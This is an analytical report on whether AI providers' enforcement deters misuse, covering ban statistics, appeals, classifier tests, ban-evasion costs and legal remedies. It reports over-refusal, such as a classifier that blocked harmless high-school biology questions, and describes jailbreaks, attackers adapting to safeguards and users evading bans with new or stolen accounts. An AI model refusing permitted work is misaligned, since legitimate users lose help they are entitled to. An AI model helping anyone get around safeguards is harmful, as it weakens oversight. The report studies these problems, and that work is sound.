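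The figures up to 2018 may overstate the interventions' effects because Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, and then matched these periods to events in the news. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) provide a second estimate for December 2018 in *DDoS Hide & Seek*. They examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for the December 2022 seizures as an upper limit.

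In December 2022 the police took down 48 booters, about half of those operating, and 23 of them never came back. The other 25 returned under new web addresses, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, and all 11 returned, typically within two days. Nine of these had also been taken down in December, and they were typically back online within an hour of registering a new address. The first round seems to have driven out the least committed operators and given the others practice at getting back online.

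Booters that reopened at new web addresses got 80% to 90% fewer visits than their original sites had. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so many customers had probably found new booters or other methods. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited another one, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives. After the 2018 seizures, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

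There is also some evidence of deterrence. Two operators whose booters the police had seized openly gave up and offered their source code for sale or their services as programmers. On a large hacking forum, people expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. But a few forum posts can't show how many customers stopped, and the total number of attacks suggests that those who did were soon replaced.

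Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper measure aimed at people who had not yet bought an attack. From December 2017 to June 2018, it paid for Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets had been rising but stopped growing while the advertisements ran, whereas attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began to rise again within a few months of the campaign's end. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results, so the British success may have been partly luck.

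Collier and colleagues doubt that the advertisements worked by making people weigh the risks. Many young customers believed that buying an attack was more or less legal, and the advertisements corrected them. If that correction explains the effect, the advertisements worked as guidance rather than deterrence, and an AI provider could expect a similar benefit only for misuse that users wrongly think is allowed.

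Making booters harder to pay for also discouraged customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. The booter probably remained profitable, but the low rate of switching suggests that even a moderate obstacle can stop casual offenders when it affects every purchase, whereas a seizure is an obstacle only until the next website opens.

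Among these cases, the booter operators most closely resemble a person banned from a chatbot for profitable misuse. They lost a web address and could buy another, much as a banned user may be able to open another account. But the police also arrested several operators, which is a far more serious threat than most AI users face. Returning operators also had to win back customers who no longer knew where to find the site, while a fraudster with a new chatbot account can continue as before. A ban without identity checks may therefore hold back a determined user for less time than a seizure held back a booter.

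## How much misuse AI providers detect and punish

Almost all the evidence on enforcement comes from AI providers themselves, because outsiders cannot count attempts to misuse their models the way researchers counted booter attacks with their own decoy servers. Providers publish how many accounts they close and how their safeguards perform in tests, but neither figure shows what share of misuse they catch.

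### From a flagged message to a closed account

Enforcement usually starts with a classifier, an automated system that checks what users send and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can check one conversation for different kinds of violation at once. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar checks, along with reports from users.

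OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company checks for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on these subjects. A slower model then assesses whether the answer would give dangerous help, and blocks it if so. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity resembles the patterns that precede harmful answers, the system pauses the answer until another check has finished.

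Blocking an answer is only technical prevention, but punishment becomes possible when the provider considers the whole account. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who can look for patterns such as repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI also described a system that tracked each account's violations and automatically warned users that they might lose access.

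Specialist teams investigate organised operations, sometimes too late to protect the first victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key, a password that lets a program use a model. In another breach, the same loose network went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The key belonged to a victim, so cancelling it would take a tool away from the thieves without closing any account of their own.

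OpenAI can respond to a risky account by monitoring it more closely, making the model refuse more of its requests, restricting its access to advanced capabilities, suspending it, or banning it. It may also invite the user to apply to a programme for vetted researchers. Some of these measures can prevent harm without deterring anyone, because users may not notice them.

A business that builds on OpenAI's models can tag each request with an identifier for the customer who made it. OpenAI can then act against one customer without cutting off the whole business. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may have to choose between punishing many innocent people and letting the offender continue.

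Users can appeal, and OpenAI promised in its 2024 report that a person would read each appeal against a closed account. It also said that human reviewers typically judged the violations that could lead to closure. Anthropic could hardly have people review every ban, because it banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. At five minutes per account, that would take about 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, so most of these bans are probably automatic.

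### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic (2025) began publishing ban totals with the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the half-year before. The last column of the table divides reversals by appeals:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
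| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Not all of these bans were for misuse. In its report on the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. Starting with the next report, it has also mentioned violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. The total can therefore include both people who write ransomware and people who do their homework with Claude in an unsupported country. The wording changed before the jump in 2026, so it cannot explain the jump, but a campaign against users in unsupported countries could.

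The totals also count accounts rather than people. A single operator who opens accounts in bulk can add thousands to the total, and a person who returns after a ban may be counted more than once. The total would also rise as the number of users grew, even if the share who misused the model stayed the same.

Anthropic publishes no estimate of how many accounts broke the rules without getting caught. The detection rate is the share of violating accounts that a provider identifies, and ban totals help estimate only how many it identified. For early 2026, 11.4 million correct bans would mean a detection rate of 57% if 20 million accounts had broken the rules, but only about 6% if 200 million had.

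Ban totals can rise while deterrence is working. Suppose a million people would misuse a model and the provider catches 10% of them, so it bans 100,000. It then improves its classifiers enough to catch 30%, and half of the would-be offenders give up when they hear about it. The provider now bans 30% of the remaining 500,000, or 150,000 people, so bans have risen by half even though misuse has halved. A falling total is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's bans dropped by 37% in early 2025, which could mean that fewer people misused Claude or that Anthropic caught fewer of those who did.

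Anthropic's reports of child abuse material show how much counts of misuse depend on detection. The company reported 421 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the second half of 2024, and made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Between those periods it added a classifier that recognises images missing from databases of known material, and 2,018 of the later reports came from it. Most of the rest were matches with known images. Those might reflect more users, more uploads or wider scanning, but such material is very unlikely to have become 36 times as common among Claude's users.

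### Appeals and mistaken bans

About 3.5% of Anthropic's banned users appealed in each of the last two half-years, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people as it expanded enforcement, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. One faulty rule could also have caused many mistaken bans. In June 2026, a technical issue at OpenAI similarly caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", according to the status notice reproduced in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026).

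If only the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed were mistakes, about 0.4% of bans were mistaken. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the share was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably between these figures, because innocent people have more reason to appeal but many will not bother, especially if they can open another free account. The range is rough because reviewers also make mistakes and some of the appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

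None of this gives a false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that a provider wrongly bans. Calculating it would require knowing how many innocent accounts Anthropic has. A million mistaken bans would be 0.1% of a billion innocent accounts, but 5% of 20 million.

Mistaken bans also weaken deterrence. The threat of a ban deters misuse because people who break the rules fare worse than people who follow them, and every mistaken ban reduces that difference. A user who believes that bans are arbitrary has less reason to think that following the rules will protect their account.

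### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published much more detail about a small group of serious offenders. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. The most common project was developing malware, which 560 of the accounts used Claude to do. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

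Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat that the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Users had shifted somewhat from preparing attacks, for example with phishing messages, to working inside networks they had already broken into.

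These figures do not prove that bans fail to deter serious attackers, because they could also arise if bans deterred many low-risk users. Suppose there were 1,000 such accounts in the first half, of which 335 were medium risk or higher. If fear of a ban then drove away 60% of the 665 low-risk users, 266 of them would remain. The riskier accounts would then make up 56% of the total, even though there were still only 335 of them.

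Guru and colleagues think instead that the increase came from attackers using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. This is plausible because the models improved a great deal that year, which gave attackers more reason to use them for difficult steps. But the study cannot separate these causes because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught. It leaves out anyone who gave up the idea of an attack or attacked without being noticed.

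Guru and colleagues narrowed the selection further by choosing only those accounts banned for cyber misuse that had enough detail to map the users' methods. Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts for all reasons in 2025, so the study covers roughly one in 2,600 bans. Users who wrote a lot of malware before Anthropic stopped them would leave more detail than users it stopped at the first request.

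Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to catch the behaviour that the study associates with high risk. This will make the next sample harder to compare with this one, because the adjusted classifiers will flag more high-risk users even if the actual number stays the same.

### What other providers publish

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but no worldwide total for banned accounts or appeals. OpenAI sent 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. The difference is weak evidence of how often people misuse either service, because the number of reports also depends on how many people use each one and how many images they upload.

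The European Union requires both companies to report on how they moderate content there, using a standard template. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data count individual actions, so blocking a shared conversation and closing the account count as two. OpenAI also files warnings under the heading for suspensions, which makes the data much less useful for studying specific deterrence.

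Anthropic's EU report covers only some features of Claude.ai. Google's EU reports cover YouTube and other very large services, and figures on videos or search results cannot be used to estimate misuse of its Gemini models. The reports therefore can't be used to compare the AI providers, even though they follow a common template.

The providers also publish case studies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that generated social media posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators broke its rules by using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get access. One group asked ChatGPT to edit a document in which it planned backup accounts in case social networks closed its existing ones.

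These cases show that some people misuse AI models despite the threat of a ban, and that providers catch some of them. OpenAI does not say how many accounts the two groups had or how long the accounts were active before it closed them. Even with those details, case studies could not show how many similar operations went undetected, because a provider can describe only the operations it has found.

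### Detection and false positives in tests

Tests provide the missing denominator, because the testers know which requests are harmful. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra together with its safeguards, and OpenAI ran its own test of the model alone. The table compares the results with those for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
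| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI: severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: benign biology requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In both tests, the newer model stopped more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. The two tests give different estimates of how many harmful requests get through, presumably because they contain different requests and count refusals differently. SecureBio's count includes "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without answering the question.

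These figures measure prevention, not how often a violation leads to a sanction. A provider can block a request without holding it against the account, or answer a request and later ban the person who sent it. OpenAI has deliberately made its safeguards stricter about patterns than about single requests. It is less worried about one dangerous biology answer getting through because it expects that an attacker would need help many times. Its stated aim for GPT-5.6 was likewise to make malicious cyber use "at scale" harder. Such a system might catch most of the accounts that commit many violations, even if it misses many individual violations.

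OpenAI also tests the monitor that flags dangerous conversations. The test set combines difficult cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour OpenAI has not yet seen. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the result cannot be applied directly to live traffic. Investigators can supply only the misuse they have found. If some scammers use a method that nobody at OpenAI has noticed, the test may not include it, and the monitor could score well while missing all of those scammers.

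Attackers also adapt to whatever a provider deploys. OpenAI tested its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. But the prompts came from systems that OpenAI had instructed to defeat earlier models, so the 5.8% figure exaggerates how vulnerable GPT-5.6 Sol was to ordinary users. GPT-6 Astra's resistance may also fall once attackers start working on it. OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks for cyberattacks as well, and tried to fix the ones it found.

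Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's strongest type of model, provides better evidence about false positives in actual use. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would affect many legitimate users. In a test published on seconds0.pages.dev, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including every question on high school biology but none on mathematics or philosophy.

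In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If those results are right, most of the biology fallbacks at launch were for questions that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, though it expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

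Anthropic could accept so many false positives because each one barely inconvenienced the user. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the fallbacks at about 5% and argued that the realistic alternative was to use Opus all the time. Banning 5% of users on the same evidence would be hard to defend. Punishing users requires a much more accurate system than withholding answers, so providers will probably sanction only some of the misuse that their classifiers block.

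### Why the strongest models were missing from the misuse cases

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage, large data thefts and networks of fake dating apps. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. It was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. The rest used the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Several explanations for the near absence of Fable and Mythos are more likely than successful deterrence.

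According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. This restriction is the obvious barrier to misuse, since criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. The threat of punishment might also deter the partners, which are known organisations with a great deal to lose, but there are few of them and Anthropic presumably chose partners that had no wish to attack anyone.

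Fable 5 was open to paying customers for less than three of the nine months the report covers, because in early June 2026 Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before a public release. Investigations take time, and the report describes only the most notable cases, so a few months of access might not have produced one even if people misused Fable 5 as often as Opus.

Technical prevention probably explains much of the rest, and Anthropic gives this explanation for cyberattacks. Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry. An attacker whose requests kept going to Opus would gain little from paying for Fable and might choose Opus from the start. The Russian group in the report targeted more than 20 organisations with the weaker models, so it may not have needed a stronger one.

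Anthropic can count only the misuse it finds, and an attacker skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers may also be skilled at hiding from investigators. The distillation case shows that at least one group was willing to break the rules on the strongest models. A weaker model is usually useful to a scammer but not to a company that wants to copy the best one.

Deterrence explains the pattern poorly because attackers risked much the same punishment whichever model they misused. The same usage policy covers Opus and Fable, and Anthropic can close an account for misusing either one. If fear of a ban kept attackers away from Fable, it should have kept them away from Opus too. Deterrence could explain the difference only if attackers believed that Anthropic watched Fable more closely. They may well have, since the fallbacks made the monitoring obvious, but no one has asked attackers what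 they believed.

### Data that would reveal deterrence

A provider that measures misuse before and after a change in enforcement could announce the change to only a random half of its users, much as the company behind Pigg Party did with its warnings. It would have to count attempts that its model refused as well as those that succeeded. If attempts fell only among users who saw the announcement, then growth, news and changes in the model could not explain the difference.

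Such a test would need a lot of conversations, because violations are rare. Anthropic found a rate of 0.002% for violations of its election rules. At that rate, a provider would need to examine roughly 2.3 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a halving of violations from random variation. That is about nine times as many as Anthropic's check covered. Scams or malware might be more common and need smaller samples.

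To measure specific deterrence, the provider could report what share of users broke the same rule again within, say, 90 days of a warning that left their account open. It would also need a comparison group, since some people would have stopped without a warning. The method in Hansen's study of drink-drivers could provide one without withholding warnings from dangerous users. If the provider warns accounts above a threshold risk score, those just above it should closely resemble those just below. A clear difference in their later behaviour would probably be due to the warning, provided users did not know the threshold.

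The EU's template for DSA transparency reports already covers some of this in a table on "appeals and recidivism", which is listed among the files in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026). The AI providers could add repeat violations after a warning, and report warnings separately from suspensions.

Random audits would reveal misuse that classifiers miss. An auditor would take a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not, and check each one against the policy. If the audit found 100 violations and the classifiers had flagged 60 of them, the detection rate would be about 60%. Users would reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations, so a model might have to do most of the reading and remove personal details before a person checked the result. The EU requires yearly independent audits only for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users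 in the EU. Anthropic was well below that threshold in late 2025, so any such audit would be voluntary.

A provider could also hire testers to break its rules from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the enforcement team. This would show what share of the accounts the provider catches, how quickly it sanctions them and how many violations occur first. The provider could then compare these results with how likely and how swift its users believe punishment to be. The test could not show whether the threat of punishment deters anyone, because the testers would be instructed to keep breaking the rules.

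## What a ban costs the person banned

Whether users have much reason to fear a ban depends on what they would lose (the fourth premise) and how easily they could do the same thing elsewhere (the sixth). Better data on detection would show only how likely a ban is.

Part of the cost is whatever disappears with the account, such as saved conversations, the rest of a subscription, or software that stops working. The banned user can then open a new account, switch to another tool or give up, and will presumably choose whichever costs least. So:

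*Cost of a ban = what the user loses with the account + the smallest of (replacement cost, loss from switching, loss from giving up)*

Replacement cost is the money, time and risk it takes a banned user to regain equivalent access. Suppose a fraudster earns $2,000 a month with one chatbot and could earn $1,700 with another. He would lose $2,000 a month by giving up or $300 a month by switching. But if he can get a new account for $5 and an hour's work, that is all he loses. His earnings give him a strong reason to continue, but they don't increase his loss from the ban as long as new accounts stay that easy to get.

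### Free, paid, corporate and verified accounts

| Type of account | What the user loses with it | What the user needs in order to return |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Saved conversations and settings | A new email address or phone number |
| Paid | The same, plus any unused subscription | Possibly a new payment method as well |
| Company contract | A working product, staff access, perhaps customers | The provider's consent, or time to rebuild on another model |
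| Identity-verified | Access tied to a legal identity | Someone else's identity, or a successful appeal |

A ban matters least when people can use the service anonymously. Henderson and Lemley (2024) noted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that OpenAI let people use one version of ChatGPT without logging in. A paid account is a little harder to replace, but a $20 subscription is a minor business expense for a successful fraudster.

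A company that sells a product built on one provider's model has far more to lose from a ban than an anonymous user does. Its product may stop working the same day, and it can't easily come back under another name, because its customers, contracts and bank account are all tied to the old one. It can reduce the risk by designing its software to work with several providers' models, in which case recovering from a ban might take a few days of engineering. An employee who causes the ban may also face the informal penalty of losing their job.

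How much a user loses in a ban depends mostly on the account's legitimate uses. Someone who has used the same free account for two years to plan lessons and keep notes could lose a lot of work, while a scammer who opened an account yesterday to write scam messages loses nothing worth keeping. A ban can therefore hurt someone banned by mistake more than someone who misused the model, which weakens bans as a deterrent.

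### The price of a new account

Many online services text a code to check that each new account has a real phone number. An underground market sells these verifications in bulk, and researchers at the University of Cambridge track its prices on more than 500 platforms. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian one, $0.26 with an American one, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one.

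The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer account verifications, and puts the typical price across all services at around 50 cents. At that price, a scammer who lost an account every week would spend about $26 a year on verifications. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

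The true replacement cost is somewhat higher. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If both charged the American average of 26 cents, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and less than 30 cents from the second. A platform may also block a buyer's internet address after a failed attempt, and a provider can check more than a phone number.

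The time it takes to replace a banned account probably matters more than the money. A fraudster who values his time at $20 an hour and spends half an hour setting up a new account loses $10, many times the price of the verification. An ordinary user may not know that this market exists or may not want to deal with it, so the Cambridge prices better reflect the cost of a ban to a professional than to a student who has been harassing a classmate.

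Verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. But on most platforms, a person can register an account with a number from one country and use it in another. The cost of replacing a banned account therefore depends on the cheapest country whose numbers the provider accepts, so strict rules in Japan do little to protect a service that also accepts cheaper British numbers. A provider could require a number from the country where the customer lives, but this would cause trouble for migrants and travellers.

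Outsiders can also use the price of verifications for a provider's service to gauge how well it keeps banned users out. The price should rise if the provider gets better at spotting accounts that sellers create in bulk, but it also rises with demand. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying more of them.

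### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's earlier dealings with her in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged her ChatGPT account in 2025, and the company sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI closed the account that June for violating its usage policy. It considered telling the police, but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required for a referral.

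She then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who came back, but it missed her. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then told the police.

In terms of the six premises, OpenAI noticed the violation and imposed a sanction, but the sanction did not keep her off the service. This is only one case, and it is known because of the shootings. If other people with violent plans gave up after a ban, their cases would not make the news. It is also unclear whether a more effective ban would have prevented the shootings, since she could have carried them out without a chatbot.

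O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of repeat violators, and periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag potential violence. The company had already relaxed its criteria for referrals, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI sees a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it closed in June 2025. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

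OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that a ban may include closing a user's other accounts and taking steps to stop them from opening new ones. If this works, a banned account becomes harder to replace for anyone OpenAI can recognise.

### Referrals to the police

A police referral is a much heavier sanction than a ban, and a new phone number doesn't undo it. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. If there were only 200 million, the rate would be about one referral per million users in three months. The rate must be far higher among users planning violence, but nobody knows how many such users there are.

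OpenAI refers users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, which excludes most misuse. A person who writes fake reviews or ordinary phishing messages has little reason to expect to be reported. Child sexual abuse material is the main exception. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported it roughly 300 times as often as it referred users to the police in the third quarter.

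More referrals would also require more people to judge them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews. Lower thresholds would send this team more cases, including more from novelists and people in distress who don't intend to hurt anyone. Some of these people might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police visit, and OpenAI would then see fewer warning signs.

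The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge push OpenAI to refer more users to the police. Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing it for negligence. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported 30 new suits in September, which David Eby, the province's premier, blamed on OpenAI's walking away from mediation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that these suits allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, a claim the company denies.

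OpenAI is also challenging an order to give documents to British Columbia's privacy commissioner, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, except for passages about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

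These suits threaten the provider, and affect users only through how the provider responds. A provider may face dozens of plaintiffs if it fails to report a killer, but usually a complaint at most if it reports a harmless person, so it has a reason to report too many people.

### Moving to other accounts and models

A banned user may not need an account of their own. The data thieves in Anthropic's 2026 report used a victim's stolen API key, so the victim stood to lose access and perhaps to pay the bill. Others buy accounts that someone else opened. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of this trade by the security firm DomainTools, found a seller offering high-trust advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. That is far more than the price of a text message, so a platform can raise replacement costs by giving established accounts privileges that new ones lack. However, those privileges also make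 established accounts more attractive to thieves.

Switching providers may be even easier. Many people already use more than one chatbot, and a ban from Anthropic does not by itself close an account with OpenAI or Google. If providers shared lists of banned users, as casinos do with cheats, a ban would be a much heavier penalty, including for people banned by mistake. At present, they can use a competitor's model while they appeal. With a shared list, one faulty classifier could cut them off from every major model at once.

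Someone banned from a closed model can switch to an open-weight one, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without an account and no provider can take away. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and how much that lag hurts a banned user depends on the task. A phishing email needs to be fluent and plausible, and models have been able to write one for years, so a scammer loses almost nothing by using a weaker model. Breaking into a well-defended network may take a long series of difficult steps, and a weaker model that fails at one of them may be of very little use to the attacker.

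An open model's lag behind the best models matters most when the offender is competing against people with better tools. An open model that is six months behind may find the software flaws that the best model found six months ago, but defenders may have fixed them by then. A task with a fixed standard, such as writing convincing fake reviews, gets no harder as the best models improve. Because open models also improve, a ban from the strongest model hinders that kind of misuse less each year.

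Casual users may give up even when a substitute exists. When customers of one booter (a DDoS-for-hire service) could no longer pay with PayPal, few switched to Bitcoin. Setting up an open-weight model is probably more trouble for a first-time user than switching to Bitcoin, although many websites and apps now offer such models ready to use.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

If a ban is too small a loss to deter someone, a provider might threaten to sue. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this threat has much legal force. Whether users have agreed to a contract is only part of the difficulty. Most American courts hold people to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, and Anthropic already requires people to accept its terms before they open an account.

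Copyright law poses the greater difficulty. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' outputs or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because no human writes them. A company without copyright may try to get similar control through a contract, but the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

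American courts disagree about how far this principle reaches. In 1996 one appeals court ruled that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and can therefore stand. In 2022 another rejected a claim by Genius, a website that accused Google of breaking its terms by copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was using a contract claim to try to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. In 2024 a California judge went further in a case about data a company had collected from X, formerly Twitter. He held that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

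These rulings mainly threaten terms that forbid customers to train a competing model. Rules against misuse, such as bans on impersonating people or writing malicious code, are more likely to be enforceable because they protect privacy or safety and don't simply restrict copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing a group that had used ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign, and arguing that it objected to the harm the group caused, regardless of who owned the text. They think such policy arguments could persuade some courts, but expect enforcement to be difficult in most cases.

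A provider that won a lawsuit against a user might not collect much. Courts usually award damages for the claimant's own loss, and when a scammer uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner bears most of the loss. The provider would also have to identify the scammer and find out whether he had any money to pay.

Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can still generally ban someone, whether or not a court would enforce its other terms. Unenforceable threats can also deter people who believe them, but those people are likely to be cautious and law-abiding. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. If lawmakers did this, providers would have a reason to keep their policies short and include only terms they mean.

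### Lawsuits and prosecutions

When Henderson and Lemley published their paper in December 2024, they knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms. That same month, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft accused the group of using stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud service and selling that access to people who made abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. The complaint relied on computer fraud and racketeering laws, among others, so Microsoft did not need to test whether its usage policy was enforceable.

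The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and reported that members of the group had started blaming one another. Like the forum posts after the booter seizures, this suggests that some offenders were frightened, but not that they stopped. A judge in Virginia has little practical power over a defendant in Iran. The case also depended on stolen credentials, so a provider would find it harder to bring similar claims against someone who misused their own account.

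Criminal law carries the heaviest penalties. Henderson and Lemley mention American criminal cases against people who used AI to make child sexual abuse images. They also mention a civil suit that San Francisco's city attorney filed in August 2024 over websites that used open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Public authorities brought these cases under laws that apply regardless of what a usage policy forbids.

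A provider adds to the threat of prosecution only if its records or referrals make a conviction more likely. Governments can request a suspect's conversations, and OpenAI publishes totals for such requests. The police usually make them because they already have a suspect, so the totals are weak evidence of the risk to someone whom nobody suspects. The Tumbler Ridge ruling may make users more aware that their chats can become evidence. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. An offender who wants to leave no such record has another reason to choose an open-weight model.

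### Licences for open-weight models

Almost every means of enforcement fails once a model is on someone else's computer. The developer can't see what the user does with it and has no account to close. Revoking the licence doesn't delete the file, and the user can alter the model, including its safeguards.

The developer's legal position is also weaker than for a hosted model. Traditional open-source licences depend on copyright. A person who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the work and becomes an infringer. If the weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the developer must instead show that the user agreed to a contract. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download a Llama model from the official source, but other people upload copies with the terms altered or missing. A contract binds only people who agree to it, so it may not bind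 someone who downloads one of these copies.

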